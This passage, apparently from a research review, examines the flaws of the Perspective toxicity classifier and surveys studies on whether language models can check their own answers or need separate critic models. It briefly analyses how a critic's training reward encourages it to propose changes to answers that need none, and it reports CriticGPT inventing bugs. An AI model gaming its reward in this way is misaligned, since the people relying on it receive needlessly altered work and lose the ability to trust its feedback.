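A system can lower its toxicity score by avoiding a subject, and RealToxicityPrompts does not penalize this. Xu and colleagues cite Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam. To detect such gaps, researchers often test how well a model predicts ordinary text about different groups. Welbl and colleagues found that a model trained on filtered data predicted text about actresses less well than text about male actors, although the original model had predicted both equally well. Among the ethnic groups they tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans.

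This test can miss over-blocking when the filter acts on finished output. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's outputs, it can raise the average loss per token, a logarithmic measure of improbability, by at most

−ln(ε)/*n*

where *n* is the length of the text in tokens. If the filter accepts one output in ten and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.023, while the unfiltered model's loss was about 2.4. A filter could therefore reject almost everything the model wrote about actresses and barely change the result. A large gap between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

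Average refusal rates can hide such gaps between groups of users, just as they hid the false alarms on chemistry questions. A filter that refuses 0.05% of harmless queries overall would refuse 2.5% of one group's harmless queries if that group sent 2% of the queries and received all the refusals. Developers therefore need to report error rates separately by dialect, language and topic.

### Veiled hostility and other languages

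The opposite problem is missed abuse. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and they cite 2025 research which found that Perspective systematically missed implicit hate, where the reader needs background knowledge to see the hostility. Even if nobody intends it, a rewriting system could lower the score without removing the insult, for example by replacing a slur with a sneering allusion.

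Perspective also labelled some replies to hate speech as hateful, presumably because such replies mention the groups under attack. Its best F1 score for detecting incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress was 0.33, measured against human labels. Perspective was not designed specifically to detect incivility, so this result partly shows the risk of using its score for other purposes. A 2025 comparison found that Perspective performed very poorly on real-world hate speech, but still better than academic classifiers. Switching to an academic classifier might therefore make a test more independent but less accurate.

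Toxicity scores are not comparable across languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A 2025 study found that German text received higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages. A system that rewrites text until its toxicity score falls below 10% might therefore barely change the Hindi insult but keep rewriting harmless German. The experiments by Gou, Mousavi and Welbl and their colleagues all used English.

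Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation did not mention. This makes no difference for the short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but an insult in the third paragraph of a chatbot's answer would not affect the score.

### A measuring tool that changed and is about to close

Jigsaw retrained Perspective several times without announcing every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts and found that the number of prompts rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 in the scores published in 2020 to 11,676. The paper also rescored the output of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd on the share of toxic outputs, although its text had not changed.

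Later versions of Perspective usually gave the same text a lower score, which affects comparisons between papers. Gou and colleagues ran their experiments in early 2023 but copied the figures for GeDi, DExperts and other methods from earlier work, so their newer system probably had an advantage. The comparison between ChatGPT with and without criticism is safer, because they produced both results themselves in the same period.

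These experiments will soon be impossible to repeat because Jigsaw is closing Perspective. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026. Jigsaw planned to stop handling requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. After the closure, nobody will be able to run CRITIC's toxicity test with its original critic or grade a new system on the original scale.

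Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on those texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but the archive has no scores for new output. They can also use a new classifier to compare old detoxification methods if the original papers released the generated texts. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers release these texts with the date they were scored.

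### Better ways to measure toxicity

One proposal is to replace the single toxicity score with several labels, such as threat, insult and identity attack. This would show whether a method removes threats or only swear words. Perspective already had such labels, but Jigsaw defined each in one sentence and did not explain how they related to overall toxicity. Threat scores were also less stable than toxicity scores, and their distribution shifted about twice as far between 2020 and 2023. Separate labels make a result more specific, but each label needs to be validated against human judgments.

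A classifier can also read a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open-weight classifiers from Meta and Google, work this way. A developer could tell such a classifier to allow reclaimed slurs or quotations, which isn't possible with a fixed toxicity score. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement, but they warn that the definition of harm now depends on whoever writes the prompt, and that developers rarely track changes to prompts carefully. They did not measure how often these classifiers make mistakes. A written policy doesn't prevent over-blocking by itself. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers learned from examples based on a written policy, but they still often flagged harmless chemistry questions.

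The evidence is strongest for combining automatic scores with human ratings. Welbl and colleagues used Perspective to find the rare high-scoring texts, had people rate more of these than a random sample would contain, and then gave those ratings less weight in the average. If 1% of a model's output scores above 0.75 but such texts make up 15% of the sample, each of their ratings counts one-fifteenth as much. This let the researchers find the false alarms among high scores without having people read thousands of harmless texts. The method can still miss implicit abuse, because low-scoring texts make up a smaller share of the sample than of the output, and each carries more weight.

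The instructions given to raters also affect toxicity labels. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1,351 tweets with and without information about dialect. Without it, raters judged that tweets in African American English could offend someone 42.5% of the time. The figure fell to 33.1% when the instructions stated the dialect, and to 30.1% when they drew attention to the author's likely race. Three-quarters of the raters were white, and some raters may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Hartmann and colleagues suggest involving the affected groups in defining toxicity, and publishing disagreements between raters instead of averaging them away.

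Human rating can also harm the raters, who have to read the abuse. In Welbl and colleagues' survey, 62% of the raters said the work affected their well-being more negatively than similar tasks without toxic text.

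## Is a separate critic better than a model that checks itself?

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether language models need outside help to improve their answers. Some reported that a model could greatly improve its work by criticising and rewriting it, while others found that the same procedure made its reasoning worse.

### The dispute over self-refinement

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, comment on it and rewrite it, up to four times. Worked examples in the prompt showed the model how to name a specific fault and propose a remedy. One draft was a program that added the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The model commented that the loop was slow, recommended the formula N(N + 1)/2, and rewrote the program to use it.

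The table shows four of the seven tasks. For dialogue, the figures are the share of comparisons that each version won.

| Task | ChatGPT, draft | ChatGPT, refined | GPT-4, draft | GPT-4, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 40.1% | 59.9% | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Share of 20 to 30 given concepts that the text includes | 44.0% | 67.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Programs made faster | 23.9% | 27.5% | 27.3% | 36.0% |
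| School maths problems solved | 74.8% | 75.0% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The average gain over all the tasks was about 20 points, but maths scores barely changed. ChatGPT responded "everything looks good" to 94% of its maths solutions, although about 25% of them were wrong. Even if all its objections were to wrong solutions, it must have approved at least 19 of every 25 wrong ones (76%). The gain exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers, so ChatGPT could repair some of its mistakes but rarely noticed them itself.

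Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested only reasoning. Two earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction, but both used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Huang and colleagues repeated this oracle setting, then removed the answer key and let the model decide whether to keep its answer. The test sets included CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. GPT-3.5 answered the full test sets, and GPT-4 answered 200 questions from each.

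| Model | Test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised twice without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Some of the oracle gains require no ability to find errors. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so once the oracle rules out a wrong first answer, four remain. Two random guesses among those four would include the right one half the time. That would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached by criticising its answers. GPT-4 gained less than it would have from random guessing, probably because it tended to keep its first answer.

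The size of the losses without the answer key depended on the prompt. The GPT-3.5 prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. One maths problem was to work out how much a man spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and buys them at four for $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but after this instruction it reported a mistake in its calculation.

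None of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried improved the accuracy of GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 Turbo lost less accuracy with a prompt that asked it to verify whether its answer was correct. After two rounds, it had fallen from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K and from 84.0% to 83.5% on CommonSenseQA, a loss of one question out of 200 on each test. Llama 2 70B fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% on GSM8K, depending on the prompt.

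On maths, neither paper found that a model could usefully correct its own solutions, so the two disagree less than their titles suggest. In *Self-Refine*, ChatGPT approved nearly all of its solutions, so little changed. When told to find problems, GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its GSM8K answers, and it turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. A prompt can change how often a model finds fault without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

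### Three questions that the early studies ran together

The survey by Kamoi and colleagues explains much of the remaining conflict by separating three questions:

1. Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own abilities?
2. Can it do so with outside information, such as search results?
3. Is the final answer better than what other methods produce?

A "best" first answer is one the model writes with the same instructions and information it has during revision. Researchers cannot answer any of the three questions in an oracle setting. They also cannot answer the first two if the first prompt is weak, because revision may improve the answer only by supplying what that prompt left out.

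The wording of the first prompt made a large difference in a task that required the model to include 20 to 30 given concepts in its output. Madaan and colleagues' first prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, but their feedback prompt asked it to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added the instruction to the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts in a single call, compared with the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues reported after seven calls. Refining these better drafts with the original feedback prompts lowered coverage to 75.1%.

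Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself in general tasks. The exceptions are tasks unusually well suited to self-checking, such as writing a list whose items the model can check separately, as in Chain-of-Verification. They say the difficult step is producing the feedback. Huang and colleagues also accept that self-refinement can help with style or safety, because models are better at judging whether a reply is inappropriate than at judging their own reasoning.

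The third question requires comparing methods that use the same number of model responses. In one popular method, called debate, several copies of ChatGPT solved a problem, read each other's solutions and revised their own. Huang and colleagues tested it with three copies on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems. A single answer was correct 76.7% of the time. Two rounds of debate, which took nine responses per problem, raised accuracy to 83.0%, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate seems to have worked as an inefficient form of voting.

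### Checking programs with and without an interpreter

A code interpreter provides a reasonably fair test of the second question, because a model can't run a program before writing it. A search engine, by contrast, could be used during drafting as well as revision. In their maths experiment, Gou and colleagues had the generator write a short program to calculate each answer. The same model then criticised the program, either with the interpreter's output or without it. The experiment included TabMWP, a set of maths problems about tables.

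| Generator | Test | First program | Checked without interpreter | Checked with interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | GSM8K | 70.1% | 68.3% | 72.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | SVAMP | 84.0% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | TabMWP | 64.6% | 84.9% | 87.6% |
| ChatGPT | GSM8K | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| ChatGPT | SVAMP | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| ChatGPT | TabMWP | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

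The first row fits the view that self-checking needs outside evidence, since the interpreter turned a small loss into a small gain. The other rows fit it less well. Averaged over the three tests, the check without the interpreter added about 5 points for both text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT, and the interpreter added a further 2.2 and 1.5 points, respectively. An interpreter shows that a program crashed or what number it printed, but not whether the program answers the question. For example, a program that adds two prices when it should subtract them runs without error.

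Kamoi and colleagues list CRITIC without tools among the negative results for self-correction. That is fair for text-davinci-003 on GSM8K and SVAMP, but ChatGPT gained 4.5 points on GSM8K without tools. The checking prompts contain their own worked examples, which may have helped as much as the criticism did.

### Does a different model family help?

None of these experiments compares how a model judges its own work with how it judges another model's. Lu and colleagues made that comparison in late 2025, testing 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Their main comparison covers 21 models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, all trained further after learning to predict text. Each model read a question and a solution, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict. The prompt described every solution as a student's work, so the models weren't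 told when they were grading their own.

The gain from verification was largest when the verifier and the generator came from different model families, smaller when they came from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from checking their own work. Compared with weaker models, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers when the answers were their own or came from the same family, and a slightly smaller share when the answers came from other families.

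Lu and colleagues conclude that models favour solutions that resemble their own. This is related to self-preference, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) described in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. To test the idea, Lu and colleagues used a separate program to convert solutions from 12 of the models into lists of numbers that represent meaning. Pairs of models whose solutions had more similar numbers had higher false acceptance rates. Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

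They repeated the analysis with a second measure of similarity, the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text. False acceptance again rose with similarity, across families (slope 0.459) and within them (0.238). Verifier gain fell as similarity rose across families (−0.183) but not within them (0.043).

A simpler explanation for part of this pattern may be that verifiers miss more errors on questions they can't solve themselves. When a model checks its own wrong answers, it has just failed every one of those questions. A weaker model's wrong answers include many on questions the verifier can solve, so the verifier is more likely to notice the errors. Two strong models also tend to write similar solutions and fail the same hard questions. A correlation between similarity and false acceptance therefore doesn't prove that similarity itself causes the verifier to accept wrong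 answers.

The contrast for strong models also arises because a more accurate generator leaves fewer errors to remove. In the earlier worked example, the better verifier gained 21.8 points with a generator that was right 60% of the time, but it would gain only 6.4 points with one that was right 90% of the time. A strong model checking itself is always checking an accurate generator, while most of the generators in other families are weaker. This makes the difference in gain look larger than the difference in judgement, but it does not explain the higher false acceptance rates.

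The DeepSeek models in the experiment are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its larger R1 model, so a Qwen2.5 model checking one of them counts as cross-family verification even though they share an ancestor. An unrelated verifier could help more than the averages indicate.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to solve

Gains depended on the task as well as the choice of model. They were largest on school and competition maths, Sudoku, and 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false so that every statement in a list holds. They were smaller on CommonSenseQA, GPQA and MMLU, which depend more on knowledge.

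Lu and colleagues explain this by how much easier it is to check an answer than to find it. To check a proposed 3SAT solution, such as *a* being true and *b* false, a verifier only has to substitute the values into each statement, while a solver may have to try many combinations. Checking a claim in chemistry, however, takes much the same knowledge as making it. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices belongs with the knowledge tasks, although it is mathematics, because the obvious way to check the product is to calculate it again.

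The result for factual recall may not apply to open-ended factual questions. All three knowledge benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the generator only has to recognise the right answer among the options, and a verifier has little to add. When the generator must produce a name unaided, a verifier can help because of the gap between recognition and recall that Davidson and colleagues measured.

### Mistakes that developers' models share

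A verifier from another developer will still share some of the generator's mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, for example, shared mistakes on stock prices at more than twice the chance rate. If two models each failed 10% of questions independently, the second would fail on 10% of the questions that the first got wrong. At twice the chance rate, it would fail on 20% of them. It could still know the answers to the other 80%, which is far better than a second copy of the first model with the same knowledge gaps. Shared failures therefore reduce the benefit of using a different model family but don't eliminate it. The verifier may also reject some wrong answers to questions that it would get wrong itself, since two models can be wrong in different ways.

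An operator can estimate the overlap by running the models on questions with known answers and counting how often they fail together.

### Why strong reasoning models gain little from another check

The gain from self-verification was close to zero for Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning models like these already check their work while solving a problem.

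To test this, they searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The low figures for the older models suggest that the wording of the questions seldom triggered a match. But a match shows only that a model wrote one of these phrases, not that it found or corrected an error.

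A comparison of Qwen models before and after the training that teaches them to reason also supports the idea that training matters. That training raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 models by 35.4% and that of Qwen2.5 models by 8.2%. The trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became more useful for checking models from other families. This is further reason to think that a strong reasoning model is more valuable for checking another model than for checking itself.

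In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how well models check their own reasoning. They planted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They tested Qwen3-4B and three DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B explicitly recovered from the planted error within its reasoning in 42.7% of cases, while the DeepSeek models did so in fewer than 6%. In 55% to 78% of cases, the DeepSeek models carried the error through to the end of their reasoning but still gave the right final answer. In one example, the reasoning ended with an answer of $20, but the reply gave the correct $18. This also happened with newly written problems, so the models had not simply memorised the answers.

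Such late recovery almost disappeared when the models made their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues report that wrong reasoning followed by a right answer occurred in at most 1.9% of all cases, including many with no error to recover from. Calculated from their results, the share of wrong conclusions that the final answer corrected was between 0% and 11%, depending on the model and the test. These figures exclude mistakes that a model noticed and fixed while still reasoning.

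Part of the difference comes from the choice of questions. The researchers planted errors in problems the models could mostly solve, while natural errors occur on problems the models find hard. Song's experiment also tested reviewers on planted errors, so it may overstate how well models find their own errors.

Models seem to have some unused ability to detect errors. Phan and colleagues compared a model's internal activity when it recovered from a planted error with its activity in ordinary runs. When they added the average difference to the model's activity in other tasks, it became better at finding mistakes, without a second model or further training.

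### Combining self-criticism with a vote

The case for self-checking has grown stronger since 2023, mostly because researchers have stopped relying on a single revision. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had a model write eight solutions to each maths problem. For each solution, the model continued or rewrote its reasoning, criticised the result and corrected it, repeating this cycle four times. A majority vote over the eight revised answers then decided the final answer, so one solution spoiled by revision seldom changes the outcome.

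They compared this with an ordinary vote over eight solutions and with a separate 32-billion-parameter verifier that picked the best of the eight. For two generators, they also tested revision without the written criticism.

| Generator | Test | Ordinary vote | Separate verifier | Revised without criticism, then vote | Revised with criticism, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 79.0% | 81.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
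| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 41.0% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH500 | 29.4% | 29.6% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 13.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 49.8% | 51.0% | – | 56.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | OlympiadBench | 20.0% | 24.0% | – | 22.5% |
| Ministral 8B | MATH500 | 59.2% | 61.4% | – | 65.8% |
| Ministral 8B | OlympiadBench | 23.5% | 24.5% | – | 29.0% |

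Self-criticism followed by a vote did better than the separate verifier in seven of the eight rows. But Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they held the number of solutions constant, not the amount of computation. Generating eight solutions and putting each through four cycles of three calls takes 104 calls per problem, compared with eight for the ordinary vote. A fairer comparison would use a vote over about 100 solutions, or a verifier choosing among that many.

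The largest gain also came mostly from revision rather than criticism. Qwen2.5-1.5B nearly doubled its accuracy on MATH500, gaining 29 points, but it still gained 26 when it revised its solutions without criticizing them first. Many of its first attempts may have failed for reasons that a second pass easily fixes, such as an unfinished solution or an answer in the wrong format. If so, this is another case of a weak first draft, and better initial instructions might have achieved much of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on OlympiadBench, revision alone gained 5.4 points over the ordinary vote, and criticism added another 2.3.

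### Learning what one does not know

A generator may also have information about its own uncertainty that an outside verifier lacks. Altinisik and colleagues tried to use this information in VeriFY, a method that trains models to question their own answers. The model may rephrase the original question, reverse it, or ask about something that would follow if the answer were true.

Many examples of such self-questioning contain a false first answer, which a model trained on the whole example may learn to repeat. The researchers therefore left the false answers in the text the model reads but didn't train it to write them. The model still learned to write the questions and judgements that followed. When Gemma-2-2B was trained on the full examples, it answered 49.3% of TriviaQA questions correctly and 13.2% wrongly. Excluding only the false answers raised these figures to 54.4% and 17.5%, so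 the model declined less often when it knew the answer.

Altinisik and colleagues summarise their results as a 9.7% to 53.3% reduction in hallucination and a 0.4% to 5.7% loss in recall, the share of questions the model knows that it still answers. Their counts for eight models on TriviaQA show a larger effect. With the version that leaves out everything up to the last false answer, wrong answers fell by 34% to 76%, while the share of questions answered correctly fell by 1.1 to 6.0 points.

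These results make a good case for learned self-checking over simply training a model to decline questions it once got wrong. With that simpler method, Gemma-2-9B gave 64.3% right answers and 6.9% wrong ones, while with VeriFY it gave 74.7% and 10.0%. The experiment did not include a separate verifier when the model was answering, so it cannot show whether one would be better than self-checking. The self-check also depended on a larger model during training to write the checking questions and judge whether the answers agreed.

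The most direct evidence that self-knowledge matters comes from an experiment in which researchers trained models on each other's examples. Qwen2.5-7B originally answered 67.6% of its attempted questions correctly. Training on its own examples raised this to about 85%, because the model then declined many questions it would have got wrong. Training on examples from Gemma-2-9B raised it to only 69.2%, and the model rightly declined just 0.3% of questions. Gemma-2-9B's examples reflected the limits of its own knowledge, which poorly matched those of Qwen2.5-7B. Examples from a smaller Qwen model raised the figure to 82.2%. A closely related model was therefore more useful than one from another family for teaching a model when to decline, whereas Lu and colleagues found the reverse for judging finished answers.

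## How capable must a critic be, and when does it make answers worse?

A critic must detect that something is wrong, correctly identify the problem, and give feedback that the generator acts on. It can have one of these skills without the others, so its size and general test scores are poor predictors of how much it helps.

### Three skills and how each one fails

Suppose a critic flags 60% of wrong answers and correctly explains the error in 70% of those, and the generator then fixes 70% of the correctly explained ones. If a wrong explanation never leads to a repair, the repair rate is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 29%. A right answer has no error to explain, so the damage rate depends only on how many right answers the critic flags and how many of those the generator changes to wrong ones. If those rates are 10% and 50%, the damage rate is 5%.

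The table starts from a generator that is right 80% of the time and changes one thing per row.

| What changes | Repair rate | Damage rate | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 5% | 81.9% |
| Critic flags only 20% of wrong answers | 10% | 5% | 78.0% |
| Critic flags 30% of right answers | 29% | 15% | 73.9% |
| Critic explains only 20% of flagged errors correctly | 8% | 5% | 77.7% |
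| Generator ignores half of all criticism | 15% | 2.5% | 80.9% |

False alarms do the most harm here because right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one. Ignoring some of the critic's advice increases the gain only if the generator ignores bad advice more often than good. If it ignores both equally often, the gain shrinks.

*LEDGE* (2026) measured these steps separately in a system that corrects generated images, where a critic identifies the error and an editing model changes the picture. The original critic flagged 65 of 888 correct images for editing, a false alarm rate of 7.3%. Editing made 23 of them worse, a damage rate of 2.6% across all 888 images.

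The same experiment shows why a test of diagnosis must include correct work. A rule that ignored the image and always named the most common error for that type of task gave the exact diagnosis for 49.1% of the faulty images. It would also have edited every correct one. Training raised a critic's rate of exact diagnosis from 33.3% to 70.8% and cut the share of correct images it edited from 22.0% to 6.5%.

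The third skill depends partly on the generator, because correct advice can still be too abstract or too hard for that generator to carry out. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that replacing a small critic with a larger one did not reliably improve revisions, and that some generators followed the larger critic's advice less faithfully.

### CriticGPT and its invented bugs

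OpenAI's CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model from 2024, was an early attempt to train the first two skills. It wrote critiques of code for human readers, not for a generator. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. The researchers trained a scoring model on these rankings and used it to reward the critic.

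Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where ChatGPT had made the errors naturally. They preferred them in more than 80% of cases with inserted bugs, but most of the critic's training data contained bugs of that kind. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Training also let the critic match what would otherwise have required a larger model. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much initial training computation to miss as few inserted bugs as the critic did.

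CriticGPT still invented problems and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, made these mistakes less often than CriticGPT alone but more often than people working without it, and they were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone. The researchers could not remove the trade-off through training. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims.

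An automatic revision loop has no person to delete the critic's false comments. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated flawless, most of them unrelated to code. When it reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. That is useful to a human reviewer, since second reviewers without a critique marked down only 6% of such answers. But if a generator had acted on every report, about three-quarters of the answers it rewrote would have had no confirmed serious fault.

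### Small critics that failed and small critics that helped

The only evidence in *N-CRITICS* that small critics fail on factual questions is a remark about the system's development. Mousavi and colleagues name Koala-13B and Vicuna-13B as examples but give no figures, so it is unclear whether the critics missed errors, objected to right answers, or both. The same two models were critics in the experiment on toxicity, where scores fell sharply, although Perspective API also contributed to the feedback.

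*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, criticised answers from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as length limits. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 AIME problems. The last two columns count a question as solved if any of the answers is right, which requires an answer key. Eight revised answers take the same number of calls to the stronger model as 16 unrevised ones.

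| Test | One answer | One answer, revised | Any of 16 answers | Any of 8 revised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 86.4% |
| IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 85.0% |

With one answer per question, the gains are about three questions on GPQA and two problems on AIME. Only the IFEval gain is large. The experiment also didn't test the stronger model revising without a critique, so some of the IFEval gain may come from the second attempt rather than the critique.

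A further test supports this suspicion. For each question, the researchers used the same critique to revise all 16 answers, choosing one that had made a right answer wrong if such a critique existed. On IFEval, at least one revised answer was right for 88.0% of questions, compared with 90.8% with ordinary critiques and 77.8% without revision. These critiques therefore produced almost four-fifths of the gain from ordinary ones. On GPQA they produced no gain, with 83.3% compared with 90.4% for ordinary critiques and 83.8% without revision.

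The task therefore explains part of the disagreement with *N-CRITICS*. A critic can tell that a text is too short from the text and the request alone, but to correct a factual error it must know the fact. Parameter counts may also be a poor measure of a critic's ability, since Qwen3-1.7B solved 40% of the AIME problems by itself and the 13-billion-parameter chatbots date from 2023.

Jin and colleagues then trained the stronger model to answer as it would after a good critique, so that users would not need the critic. They kept only critiques that led to a right answer and passed a relevance check. Average IFEval accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. Accuracy on 121 other GPQA questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% during training, but fell to 39.3% by the end.

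### Training critics by the revisions they cause

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, trained critics on the third skill directly. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization, has four steps:

1. The critic writes four critiques of an answer.
2. The generator writes five revisions from each critique.
3. A judge model compares each revision with the original answer twice, with the order swapped. A win for the revision counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
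4. The average of the ten results is the critique's utility, and training makes critiques with high utility more likely.

RefCritic also rewards successful revisions but needs an answer key, while this method can use any task that the judge can assess. The training aims to multiply a critique's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(*U*/0.1), where *U* is the critique's utility. The probability of a critique with a utility of 0.8 would therefore rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to that of a critique with a utility of 0.6.

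For comparison, the researchers also trained critics on which of two critiques the judge preferred. When people compared the two kinds of critique, the new method won 38.0% of the time and lost 29.5%. The gap was wider for the resulting revisions, with 47.5% wins and 27.0% losses, so a critique can evidently impress a reader without helping the generator much. The critics trained on preferences wrote fuller analyses but vaguer suggestions.

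The experiment also tests whether a strong generator can ignore bad advice. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the revision to the original answer, counting each tie as half a win.

| Source of criticism | Llama 2 7B as generator | Llama 3 70B as generator |
|---|---|---|
| None, generator simply revises | 58.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 64.2% | 81.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 70.0% | 92.1% |
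| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 72.1% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 82.6% | 89.1% |
| UltraCM-13B, untrained | 61.1% | 71.4% |
| UltraCM-13B, trained | 68.0% | 90.3% |

The two critics left out of the table follow the same pattern. Before this training, every small critic improved the weakest generator's revisions and worsened those of the strongest, Llama 3 70B, compared with revision without a critique. Llama 3 70B apparently followed poor advice it should have ignored. After training, all five critics helped it. Being strong therefore did not protect a generator from poor critiques, and the critic's training mattered more than its size.

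These figures are GPT-4's preferences. The next table gives accuracy across answers from five Llama generators. Auto-J is a 13-billion-parameter model built to judge answers, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Test | First answers | Revised, no critique | Auto-J, untrained | Auto-J, trained | Llama 3 8B, untrained | Llama 3 8B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 27.7% | 29.6% | 23.6% | 28.0% | 25.5% | 30.1% |
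| MMLU-Pro | 33.1% | 35.5% | 28.7% | 40.9% | 37.9% | 46.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 49.1% | 52.4% | 50.4% | 56.2% | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| GSM8K | 42.1% | 54.4% | 41.9% | 63.9% | 58.1% | 71.0% |

On GPQA, revision with the untrained Auto-J lowered accuracy by 4.1 points. It must therefore have made at least about 15% of the right answers wrong, and more if it also corrected any wrong ones. This is firmer evidence of harm than the remark in *N-CRITICS*. Part of the gain on GSM8K may reflect weak first drafts, since revision without a critique added 12 points.

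After training, the critics raised accuracy on all four tests, but Yu and colleagues report only totals, so it is unclear whether the critics spoiled fewer correct answers or just fixed enough additional wrong ones to outweigh the damage. The reward discourages damage, because a critique that leads to a worse answer earns nothing. But a critique that leaves a good answer unchanged earns only 0.5, while one that leads to a rewrite the judge prefers earns 1. The reward therefore also encourages the critic to suggest changes to answers that need none.

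A trained critic also has to beat an untrained one. In *ToolRM* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter critic checked the commands a model wrote to operate software tools. Accuracy after revision was 11.4 points higher with the trained critic than with no critic, but only 2.0 points higher than with the untrained version.

### Damage before and after training

*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) does report repairs and damage separately. Its critic, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, checked another model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems and wrote the corrected answer itself. The table gives the published percentages as counts out of 30 problems, and its last column shows the break-even accuracy at these repair and damage rates.

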